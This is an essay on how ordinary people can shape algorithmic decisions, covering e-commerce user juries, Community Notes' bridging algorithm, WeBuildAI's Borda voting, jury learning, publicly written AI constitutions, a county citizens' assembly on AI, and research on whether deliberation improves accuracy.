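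To find out how often the bias changes a verdict, Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days of the jury's work, with 1,000 cases a day. They compared the outcomes with those of two other juries, one whose members all voted like buyers and one whose members all voted like sellers. The bias changes 0.3 per cent of verdicts if only the sellers are biased and 2.2 per cent if only the buyers are. The effect is small because experienced jurors cast most votes and one or two biased votes cannot reverse a lopsided result. Even so, 2.2 per cent of the real caseload would be about 13,000 disputes.

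The simulation may be slightly optimistic. About 18 per cent of its cases were ambiguous, meaning that the first five votes split three to two. Among the real cases under the seven-vote rule, the share was 30 per cent, calculated from counts that Kwan and colleagues give in an appendix. When they simulated a mix with more doubtful cases, the upper estimate rose to 3.1 per cent.

### Why larger panels helped so little

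In the simulation, collecting more votes only partly offset a few biased ones. Raising the requirement from seven votes to 16 more than doubled the work but reduced the effect of bias by just 4.5 per cent if sellers were the biased group, and by 17 per cent if buyers were.

A larger panel averages out mistakes that jurors make independently, but not a bias that most of them share. Suppose that in a close case an impartial juror would side with the seller 52 per cent of the time, and that sympathy for buyers lowers this to 48 per cent. With 13 jurors, the seller's chance of winning falls from 56 to 44 per cent. With 31 jurors, it falls from 59 to 41 per cent, so in a case like this the bias hurts the seller more when the panel is larger.

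The other reason is that the most experienced jurors respond first. Under the seven-vote rule, the first person to vote on a case had about 243,000 experience points on average, the seventh had 118,000 and the thirteenth had 76,000. Each extra vote therefore tends to come from a less experienced and more biased juror. Doubling the intake of new jurors in the simulation also raised the effect of bias by 15 to 17 per cent, because eager newcomers took cases that veterans would otherwise have judged, and then mostly left.

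Sending doubtful cases to selected jurors worked much better. Everybody can vote at first, but if the first five votes split three to two, the software then shows the case only to jurors with at least 54,600 points. This reduced the effect of bias by 41 per cent if buyers were the biased group and by 71 per cent if sellers were, with almost no change in the number of votes. With biased buyers, the share of verdicts changed by bias would fall from about 22 in 1,000 to about 13.

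But newcomers then get less practice, and the platform needs some of them to become veterans. Kwan and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which cases with five identical opening votes go only to inexperienced jurors. It reduced the effect of bias almost as much, by 39 or 63 per cent, and produced a slightly larger number of experienced jurors. However, requiring the first five voters to be inexperienced increased the effect of buyers' bias by 54 per cent.

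The three-to-two split acts as a referral rule inside the jury. Yadav, and Wawer and Chudziak, had to predict which posts people would disagree about, but Taobao could look at the first five votes. A platform could also use such a split to decide which cases to send for discussion. It would need a stricter test, because 30 per cent of 10,000 daily disputes is 3,000, and the imaginary platform's panels have 200 places.

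Giving the hardest cases to the users with the most points would also weaken the system's legitimacy. Somebody who earned 54,600 points from purchase disputes alone would have judged 5,460 of them, so these jurors would be a small, experienced elite. That may be sensible, but sellers who distrust a jury of their customers would have to be persuaded that these jurors are still their peers.

### Larger votes on rules, and an uncertain present

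Taobao has also asked its users to vote on questions with wider consequences. Liu describes panels of 800 to 1,000 jurors for complicated cases, including one about baby bottles. "Doctor Betta" was a well-known Japanese brand, and "Betta" was an inferior copy whose name was legally registered in China. Keeping both could mislead parents, but removing a legal brand could make Taobao look unfair. The jurors voted to remove the copy.

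In 2015 Taobao set up a "House of Representatives for Taobao Rules", in which any user with a good enough credit score could vote on proposed rules. By February 2017 users had voted on 42 proposals, with more than 10,000 votes on each. In one case, Taobao proposed that sellers who missed a shipping deadline should pay buyers more. It published its reasons, and users had a week to comment and vote. A majority approved. Taobao then answered the minority's objection, that buyers would abuse the rule, by listing the existing safeguards.

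Voting on rules comes closer to deliberation than the jury does, since users could read the arguments before voting and the company answered an objection. But Taobao alone chose which rules to put to a vote, and it offered only nonessential ones, such as those that govern users' dealings with one another. Sellers could not vote on the penalties Taobao imposes on them. An employee told Liu that the aim was to prevent sellers from revolting over rule changes.

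It is unclear how much Taobao itself still uses the Public Jury. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (2025), an article on online dispute resolution (ODR), reports that Taobao moved the jury from its website to its mobile app after 2018 without a clear official explanation. The article treats the jury as still running. Liu writes that the main site used it widely by 2020 and that Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, uses it frequently now. Neither source mentions a closure, though the jury may have become less important on the main site.

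Accounts also differ on whether verdicts can be appealed. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* says that a valid verdict is final, whereas Liu says that a dissatisfied party can ask Taobao's employees to review the case. Fewer than 100 of the 618,329 disputes that Kwan and colleagues studied were marked as appealed. Many losers may not have known that they could appeal, so the low number is not strong evidence that they accepted the verdicts.

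eBay India had tried a user jury earlier, but it failed. Its Community Court, in which 21 users decided whether a seller had received unfair feedback, opened in 2008 and closed in 2011. Jurors could join only by invitation, and sellers complained that cases collapsed because too few people voted. Taobao let any qualified user apply, gave jurors points and virtual medals, and handled many more kinds of dispute, so it had far more potential jurors.

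### Juries for takeaways, second-hand goods and social media

Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, uses juries of users to settle disputes over restaurant reviews. A restaurant that thinks a bad review is unreasonable can appeal, and users vote on whether the review should appear on its page. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports that more than six million people have registered as jurors, most of them students. Jurors need a verified account and a recent purchase, and they must pass a test of five mock cases. If more than 11 people vote, the majority decides. If 11 or fewer vote, or the vote is tied, the company decides.

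The jury also has a legal use for Meituan. Chinese law forbids platforms from removing users' product reviews, and Miao Mingyu, a law professor, argues that the jury lets the company deal with unfair reviews without breaking that law. Because the company benefits from the users' authority, there is reason to ask how carefully they vote.

Some jurors have doubts about this themselves. Wang Chang, a 25-year-old user, told Sixth Tone that jurors seemed to vote based on the parties' tone or for the funniest comment. Another juror, Li Yunyi, often felt she was guessing what the majority would think instead of judging for herself. She also objected that jurors must choose one side even when both have a point, and that nobody hears from the courier, who is often at the centre of the dispute. Unlike a vote between two buttons, a discussion could at least bring out these complications.

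Jurors do discuss some cases. A Chinese newspaper article, *年轻人迷上在线“断案”* (2024) ("Young people are hooked on judging cases online"), describes them arguing in the comment sections in rival red and blue camps and forwarding cases to friends to discuss. One juror, Zhang Xiaoxiao, had rarely left bad reviews for fear of causing trouble, but came to see honest criticism as useful to other customers. Still, arguing in camps, often for fun, falls short of the balanced and civil discussion in List's definition, and jurors can vote without reading the comments.

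Xianyu has a similar "court", in which 17 volunteers settle disputes between buyers and sellers. The microblogging site Weibo has recruited users to judge misinformation and quarrels between users, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has invited its users to help moderate content. *Digital Jurors* (2025), a study based on interviews with 15 jurors from the two platforms, describes a system of blind voting. The jurors saw the task partly as a civic duty, but also as entertainment and a kind of piecework. The study found that the system had limited legitimacy.

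Entertainment may attract people more easily than it keeps them. On Taobao, new jurors had a more than 75 per cent chance of voting on the day they joined, but the least experienced jurors were about 70 times more likely to leave than the most experienced. Points and coupons also reward jurors for finishing more cases, not for deciding them carefully. Taobao at least gave the same points whether or not a juror agreed with the majority. If it had rewarded only agreement, every juror would have had Li's reason to guess what the others thought.

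### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

Under simple majority voting, a large group can outvote a small one every time. Community Notes, on the social network X, tries to solve this problem. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and the post stays up even when a note is shown.

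The algorithm looks for four quantities that together best reproduce the ratings people have given:

predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the general level of ratings. The rater term is high for people who find most notes helpful. The two viewpoints are positions on a scale that the software infers from who agrees with whom, without asking anyone about their politics. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoints is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the algorithm accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints, and it determines whether X shows the note.

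In a hypothetical example, 90 raters with viewpoint −1 and 10 with viewpoint +1 assess two notes. The baseline is 0.30 and, for simplicity, every rater term is zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average rating from the 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average over all 100 raters | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.45 |

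For Note A, the formula gives the larger group 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 + (−1 × −0.30) = 0.90 and the smaller group 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 + (1 × −0.30) = 0.30, which match the observed averages. The basic threshold for the note term is 0.40 in X's published guide to the algorithm, so X would show Note B and not Note A. Note A would have won a straight vote, but under this formula the ten raters in the minority had as much influence on the result as the 90 in the majority.

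The real calculation estimates all the terms at once and pulls them towards zero, so a note needs a lot of evidence to reach 0.40. It also needs at least five ratings, and X applies further checks before showing it.

This standard is so demanding that most notes are never published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent never reached the public. For notes in English, the published share fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025. Notes published in 2025 took 14 days on average to appear, down from 100 days or more in 2022. That is still too slow for most posts, which people read within a day or two.

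Some of the missing notes were presumably bad, and others attracted too few ratings. But the rule also produces no note when the two sides disagree, and those are the disputes that most need settling. For example, if users are divided over whether swearing at politicians is harassment, a note calling it that will probably never appear. X can leave such disputes unresolved because a post without a note stays as it was. Taobao had to decide every case because either the buyer or the seller had to end up with the money.

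The single scale of viewpoints is another limitation. It protects a minority that disagrees with the majority along the main line of division, but it does much less to protect a small ethnic or religious group whose members are on both sides of that line, even if nearly all of them find a note offensive.

Other companies have copied the idea, including Meta, which began testing its own Community Notes in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme there. Meta started from X's published algorithm. In July 2025 X began to let AI programs write notes, while people still rate them. This could produce more notes sooner, but it doesn't help opposed raters agree, and it gives them more notes to read.

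Contributors to Community Notes exchange reasons to a limited extent. A note is a short argument, usually with a link to evidence, and another contributor can write a rival note or argue that the post needs none. Raters select reasons for their ratings from a list. But they mostly judge finished text, and the algorithm identifies existing agreement rather than helping to create it. Under a change X announced in February 2026, an AI program drafts a note when contributors request one. They can rate the draft and suggest improvements, and the program revises it in response. This lets contributors influence what a note says before the final rating, but they still communicate mainly with the software rather than with one another.

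## Can people deliberate once and have the result built into the rule?

Prior deliberation takes place before the system decides any cases. A group could, for example, spend three weekends discussing whether swearing at a politician is harassment. Somebody then has to turn the discussion into something a computer can apply. Researchers have tried representing each participant's views as numerical weights, predicting how particular people would vote, and writing principles to guide a language model's training. In several of the best-known projects, though, the participants hardly spoke to one another.

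### Models that vote on people's behalf

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as shelters and food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers used to choose each recipient by hand, and on a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so a fifth of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but the staff were unsure how to balance a recipient's need against the distance a volunteer would have to drive.

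Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff set that balance themselves. The project took a year and produced 23 individual models:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that these groups had mentioned in an earlier study, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the time since its last donation.
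2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and said which should get the food. Software then found the weights that best explained the answers.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. They compared it with the learned model, without knowing which was which, and most of them chose the learned one.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.
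5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

A participant's model is a weighted sum:

score of a recipient = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

The voting rule is the Borda count. If there are m recipients, each vote gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero for its last. Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought this should depend on the group's role, and on average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors.

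In this invented example, a donation could go to one of three places, and for simplicity everyone within a group agrees.

| | Staff (46 votes) | Recipients (24) | Volunteers (19) | Donors (11) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby after-school club | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | 111 |
| Shelter | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 130 |
| Distant food pantry | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 59 |

The shelter wins because nobody ranks it last. If only first choices had counted, the club would have won with the staff's 46 votes.

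Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the staff had already allocated in 2018:

| | Staff's choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
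| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. It is less clear how much of this was due to the participants. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations more evenly still, so some of the improvement came from no longer relying on dispatchers, who tended to remember the places they had served recently. The study did not test weights that the staff or the engineers had chosen alone. It was also a simulation, in which no volunteer could turn down a trip.

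The participants mostly liked the process. All of them said including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy, and some became more sympathetic to the charity once they saw how hard the choices were. The staff learned that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about travel time. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors she cared about most.

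How the researchers asked the question also affected some of the answers. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote her scoring rule, but paid more attention to travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She eventually chose the model based on the pairs. A manager at a recipient organisation chose his handwritten rule because he thought that policy should follow from principles, even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers to new questions and his learned model predicted 90 per cent.

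Lee and colleagues say that moving between comparisons and rules supports deliberation, by which they mean that participants reflect on their own views. But participants exchanged few reasons with one another. Five of them attended a one-hour workshop, where they discussed one another's models and how much each group's vote should count. Outside the workshop, people built their models separately, and the Borda count aggregated them. The people who eat the food took no part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

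More recent work has focused on the voting. 412 Food Rescue makes the same kind of decision many times a day, and voting on each one can permanently shut out a minority. If 60 votes always go to the nearer of two recipients and 40 to the needier, the nearer wins every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which cites WeBuildAI, proposes a ranking rule designed to make decisions proportional over a series.

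*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) concerns AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute. It suggests that each model could rank the options, with a Borda count to combine the rankings as in WeBuildAI. The researchers stress that they did not try this, and that they assembled and ran their systems centrally. They also mention weighting votes by how much each model contributes to the system's performance. This basis for influence would be very different from the one in Pittsburgh, and it could favour whoever can afford to build the best model.

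### Juries of predicted people

A moderation classifier usually learns from comments that several paid annotators have labeled. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the training data record it as toxic and omit the other two opinions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps the opinions separate, so the operator has to decide openly whose opinions the classifier should follow.

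Their system learned from 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the 17,280 annotators had also given details such as their gender, race and political affiliation. The system works in four steps:

1. It learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
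2. The operator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, half of them conservative.
3. The software draws 12 matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the verdict of the median jury.

Suppose 80 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B would call a comment toxic, and the platform removes comments that more than half the jury is expected to call toxic. With two jurors from A and ten from B, the expected share is

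(2 × 80 + 10 × 30) / 12 = 38 per cent

so the comment stays up. With six jurors from each group, the share is 55 per cent and the platform removes it. The result changes when A gets a fifth seat, which raises the share from 47 to 51 per cent. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for this tipping point automatically. It finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, so an author who has lost a case could learn how much depended on the jury's make-up.

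To see what juries people would choose, the researchers surveyed 18 moderators of online communities, 16 of whom designed usable juries. On average, the proportion of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the pool of annotators behind an ordinary classifier. The juries changed the classifier's verdict on about 14 per cent of comments, which tended to be those that annotators disagreed on most. On the imaginary platform, that would be about 1,400 disputes a day.

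The 14 per cent shows that the choice of jury matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts were better. The evidence is stronger that the system represents individual annotators more accurately than an ordinary classifier does. On the five-point scale, its predictions missed an annotator's actual rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the classifier's single prediction. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. An average error of 0.6 is still large on a scale where one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic".

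Gordon and colleagues state that jury learning leaves out the deliberation of real juries. The software predicts what each of 12 people would say before hearing the others, so it cannot reproduce a juror changing her mind after another juror explains an in-joke. People could still discuss who should be on the jury. In one imagined scenario, members of an online community test various juries, agree on one, and reserve four of the 12 seats for members of whatever group a news story is about.

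An operator who skips this step can choose a jury that gives the verdicts it wants and then blame the jury for them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both risks and recommend that operators publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders experiment with alternatives. Wawer and Chudziak's 2026 method also polls simulated reviewers, but its reviewers represent assigned viewpoints, not actual people.

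### Principles written by the public

People ask chatbots too many different questions for anyone to vote on the right answer to each one. Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, uses a written list of principles instead. The model produces pairs of responses, an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and further training makes such responses more likely.

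*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran it jointly, starting with a sample of 1,002 American adults.

1. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. Altogether they contributed 1,127.
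2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275.
3. Software divided the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, then scored each statement by its support in both groups.
4. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
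5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The score in the third step multiplies the levels of agreement:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.45, while one with 86 per cent in both scores 0.74. The lowest score that got into the constitution was about 0.72. Since the score is the two shares multiplied together, and neither share can be more than 1, every included statement had estimated support of at least about 72 per cent in each group.

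*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects groups better than a simple majority would but, like Community Notes, it protects only the groups that the software detects.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. On tests of language and mathematics, the model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as the one trained on Anthropic's. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Its answers were slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

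Although Huang and colleagues call Polis a platform for online deliberation, participants could only vote and add statements. They could not question an argument or ask someone to explain a vote. This matters most when principles conflict. One of the public's principles favours the friendliest response and another the most objective one, but participants never had to decide what the model should do when a user would find the objective answer unfriendly. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say that much more human input is needed on them. The citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry had to choose between accuracy and explanation, a kind of choice that voting on separate statements does not require.

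### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

In 2024 Anthropic announced that the constitution for its Claude 3 models included a principle on disability rights taken from this research on public input. But the public did not write the constitution that Anthropic uses today. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced this long document, which explains the company's reasons as well as its intentions. According to *Claude's Constitution*, many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models.

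In December 2025, Anthropic also had an AI interview tens of thousands of its users, in 70 languages, about their hopes and fears for AI (*What 81,000 people want from AI*). Unlike a tick-box survey, the interviews let people give their reasons. But respondents talked only to the software, so they didn't have to answer each other's arguments, and Anthropic decides what to do with the results.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. For an early revision, the company ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It then compared the document with the views of more than 1,000 people it surveyed around the world. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted changes based on the disagreements.

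The people who deliberate over OpenAI's Model Spec are mostly its employees. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and representatives of various departments approve the final version. The company was pleasantly surprised by how often they reached a consensus, especially when they described the trade-offs precisely. This is a good argument for deliberation, but it would do more to support the Model Spec's legitimacy if some of those people worked outside OpenAI.

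Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, expects that such documents could one day go through official democratic processes (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, argues that some questions should not depend on a company's constitution. For example, it would leave the question of whether armed forces may use AI to identify bombing targets to legislatures, treaties and the public.

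A model may not follow its written principles, even if a sound democratic process produced them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle. OpenAI now publishes tests that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. It reports broad improvement over time but says its models don't yet fully follow the document, partly because they can learn the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. WeBuildAI mostly avoids this problem because its weights are the rule and the software applies them exactly.

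### An assembly on AI in Snohomish County

In spring 2026, a group of residents in Snohomish County, Washington, met for three weekends to decide how the county government should use AI. They argued with one another face to face, which most of these projects leave out. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from the local public radio station KNKX, reports that organisers wrote to thousands of households and chose members who resembled the county's population. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the group's size as 40, but KNKX counted 29 participants. Each received $500.

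The participants questioned experts, worked in small groups and wrote proposals, which they stuck on the walls for others to comment on. In one exercise they acted out a 911 call in which an AI operator failed to recognize that the call was about a heart attack. Some people changed their minds. One woman had arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, but came to see its value for services such as translation. A software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects.

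On the last day they voted anonymously, and a proposal needed 80 per cent support to pass. They approved 35, including that humans should always make the final decision and that employees should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. Several dozen others got more than half the votes, and the final report lists these as having "broad support". One of these said the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments. It got 79 per cent, which was one vote short if all 29 people voted.

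The county had not promised to adopt any of this when KNKX published its report, the day before the assembly was due to present its recommendations on 8 July. Councilmembers said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law. If the council does act, officials will still have to interpret the proposals. For example, an official who approves every recommendation the software makes could claim to be making the final decision. One group made a more precise proposal, that the county should stop using any system that an audit finds to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time. Others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent. A computer could apply either limit, but someone would still have to define an error.

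*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) shows how a committee's decisions can go directly into an algorithm. A citizens' committee with money to distribute first agrees on a few "impact fields", or areas where it wants to make a difference. Each member then divides points among the fields to show their importance, and the combined points affect which projects the algorithm can fund. This is a version of "first talk, then vote" in which the algorithm uses the result of the vote as a setting.

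### People who reject all the options

WeBuildAI asked participants which of two recipients should get a donation. A participant who thought that both were bad choices, or that the charity should spend its money on something other than transport, could not say so in the comparison.

Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi raised this objection in their 2020 paper *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?*. Their case study was San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned the places. The algorithm was meant to give families more choice and make the schools fairer, but in 2018 the school board voted to replace the system. Robertson and Salehi argued that satisfying individual preferences for a limited resource can get in the way of social justice. A family that can reach only two schools, both underfunded, can rank them but can't use the ranking to ask for better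 schools.

Ranking makes this worse because if someone lowers their score for every option by the same amount, the order and the Borda points stay the same. A voter who is delighted with all the options therefore has the same influence as one who finds them all unacceptable but ranks them in the same order. The system still reports a winner, and the operator can say that the community chose it.

Letting people write their own proposals helps, but organisers still decide what is relevant. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no means of reporting anything. This was reasonable, but it hid a disagreement about what kind of system the company should build. In Snohomish County, when participants raised the environmental effects of data centres, facilitators kept bringing the discussion back to matters the county controls. A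 few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to put them in an appendix.

A simple remedy is to include "do not use the system" among the options and discuss it first. On the imaginary platform, a group considering what counts as harassment should be able to conclude that software shouldn't judge jokes between friends. Organisers could also publish every proposal they exclude, with the reason, so that the operator can't claim support from people whose real objection it never recorded.

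### When views change and the rule does not

Opinions can change quickly once people start thinking about a question. In the WeBuildAI project, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons after writing their own rules, so that the software could retrain their models. If the researchers had stopped after the first session, the algorithm would have kept casting votes based on views that some participants had already revised.

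A fixed rule can still respond to new facts. When a food pantry has waited 12 weeks for a donation, the WeBuildAI models account for the delay without anyone changing a weight. But if volunteers decide after a rise in fuel prices that distance should matter more, the models can't account for that decision. Jury learning lets an operator change the composition of the jury in minutes, but every predicted juror keeps the opinions that an annotator expressed when the data were collected. If a word becomes an insult two years later, the jury's predictions won't reflect its new meaning.

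The obvious solution is to reconvene the group on a fixed schedule, though assemblies are expensive and some researchers would rather use AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. A fixed schedule prevents the operator from putting off a review because it likes the current rule. To enforce the schedule, the rule could expire unless the group renews it.

Between meetings, the operator could test whether the rule is out of date. Suppose that each year a new group of users discusses 200 recent cases without seeing what the software decided. If agreement with the software falls from 90 per cent of cases in the first year to 80 per cent in the second, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, and the operator should bring the next review forward. The test would not show whether users' values had changed or the software was handling new kinds of post, so the reviewers would have to find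 out.

The Snohomish assembly recommended a permanent alternative, a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees. One participant wanted the board to classify each AI system by risk and decide how to audit it. Such a board could deal with problems the assembly never considered. However, its members might grow close to the officials they work with, and the experts and employees would not be chosen by lot. The county could let the board adjust technical details but require a new assembly for any change to the principles.

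Lee and colleagues planned to explore an open version of WeBuildAI that would let people join and update their models at any time. This would keep the rule current with little effort. But the people who update their models would probably be those with the most time or the most to gain, so the rule could gradually come to reflect their views instead of the whole community's. Lee and colleagues also suggest that where opinions are polarised, a vote among models may not be enough and participants may need to meet and argue in public.

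## Does deliberation make the decisions more accurate?

People who meet and argue do not necessarily reach better decisions than people who vote separately. For questions with a correct answer, a classic result in probability theory even gives a reason to keep voters apart.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, who found the paradox of inconsistent majorities, also worked out in 1785 when a majority is likely to be right. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of jurors, n, vote independently, and each is right with the same probability, p. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single juror, and a larger jury does worse still. The formula adds up the chances of every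 outcome in which more than half the jurors are right:

chance that the majority is right = sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n. For a jury of 13, k runs from 7 to 13.

| Each juror is right | Majority of 13 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 77% | 98% |
| 45% of the time | 36% | 16% |

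Votes are independent if one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. Discussion breaks this independence. In the extreme case, everyone follows whoever speaks first, and 13 jurors are right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single juror. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* points out that a crowd can herd towards a wrong answer when people repeatedly see one another's answers and revise their own. But people who never speak to one another are not always independent either. A sarcastic post may fool most of them in the same way, and many of Taobao's jurors sympathised with their own side of the market.

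Discussion can make up for the lost independence because it lets jurors share evidence and correct each other's errors. Suppose a user reports a post as a threat, and only one of 13 jurors recognises it as a song lyric. She will probably lose a silent vote 12 to one, but in a discussion she can tell the others, who can look up the lyric.

If a discussion always ends in agreement, the jurors are all right or all wrong together. When each juror alone is right 60 per cent of the time, their agreed answer has to be right more than 77 per cent of the time to beat a vote without discussion. When each juror alone is right only 45 per cent of the time, the agreed answer has to be right more than 36 per cent of the time. Deliberation can therefore improve accuracy most on questions that most people get wrong at first.

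### Group polarisation

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. For a group whose members all start on the same side of a neutral point, *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) defines polarisation as the group's average position moving further from that point after discussion. For example, five jurors might rate a post from −5 (certainly keep) to 5 (certainly remove). If they all start above 0 and their average rises from 2 to 3.5, they have polarised. The paper explains that members with extreme positions find it easier to form a majority, which then draws in the rest.

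In an experiment in Colorado, Cass Sunstein and colleagues had liberals and conservatives discuss three political issues in separate groups. According to *The Empty Chair* (2025), the liberals moved further left and the conservatives further right. If those issues have correct answers, the two groups cannot both have moved towards them. The paper also cites later work in which even like-minded groups became less extreme when the discussion had enough structure.

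If a group already leans towards the correct answer, polarisation may only make it surer of that answer. Polarisation also need not change a yes-or-no verdict. *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs* (2021) reports that mock juries tend to decide the way a two-thirds majority already leans, and that without such a majority they usually acquit or fail to agree. A jury that follows its initial majority gives the same verdict as a vote without discussion, so it can't be more accurate. Deliberation improves accuracy only if correct minorities win over mistaken majorities more often than mistaken minorities win over correct majorities.

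### Estimates from small groups

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first wrote down their own answers. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, each person could revise any of their own eight answers.

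The average of four group answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. Individuals' average error also fell by 31 per cent after the discussion. A second chance to think doesn't explain this, because averages improved by less than 3 per cent on questions that people answered again without discussing them. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together, and had relied less on averaging their guesses.

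But the answer from a single group was no more accurate than the average of five people's separate guesses. The large gain came from combining the answers of several groups. Discussion made estimates within each group more alike, as critics would expect, but it also increased the differences between groups, so their errors could partly cancel out. Taking each revised estimate from a different group reduced the error by another 26 per cent on average, compared with taking several from the same group.

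This suggests that a platform with 15 jurors should divide them into three groups of five that do not communicate with each other, instead of holding one large discussion. If each group is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, then by the jury theorem the majority of the three will be right 78 per cent of the time. However, Navajas and colleagues tested numerical estimates, which can be averaged, and not verdicts such as "keep" or "remove", which have no useful average. Their main comparison also uses only the 280 groups with complete records, out of a possible 946.

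For numerical estimates, the research summarised in *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) supports having people answer alone, discuss the question with everyone able to take part equally, and then use the group's opinion. Content moderation mostly requires people to choose between categories, so studies of labelling are a closer comparison.

### When annotators argue

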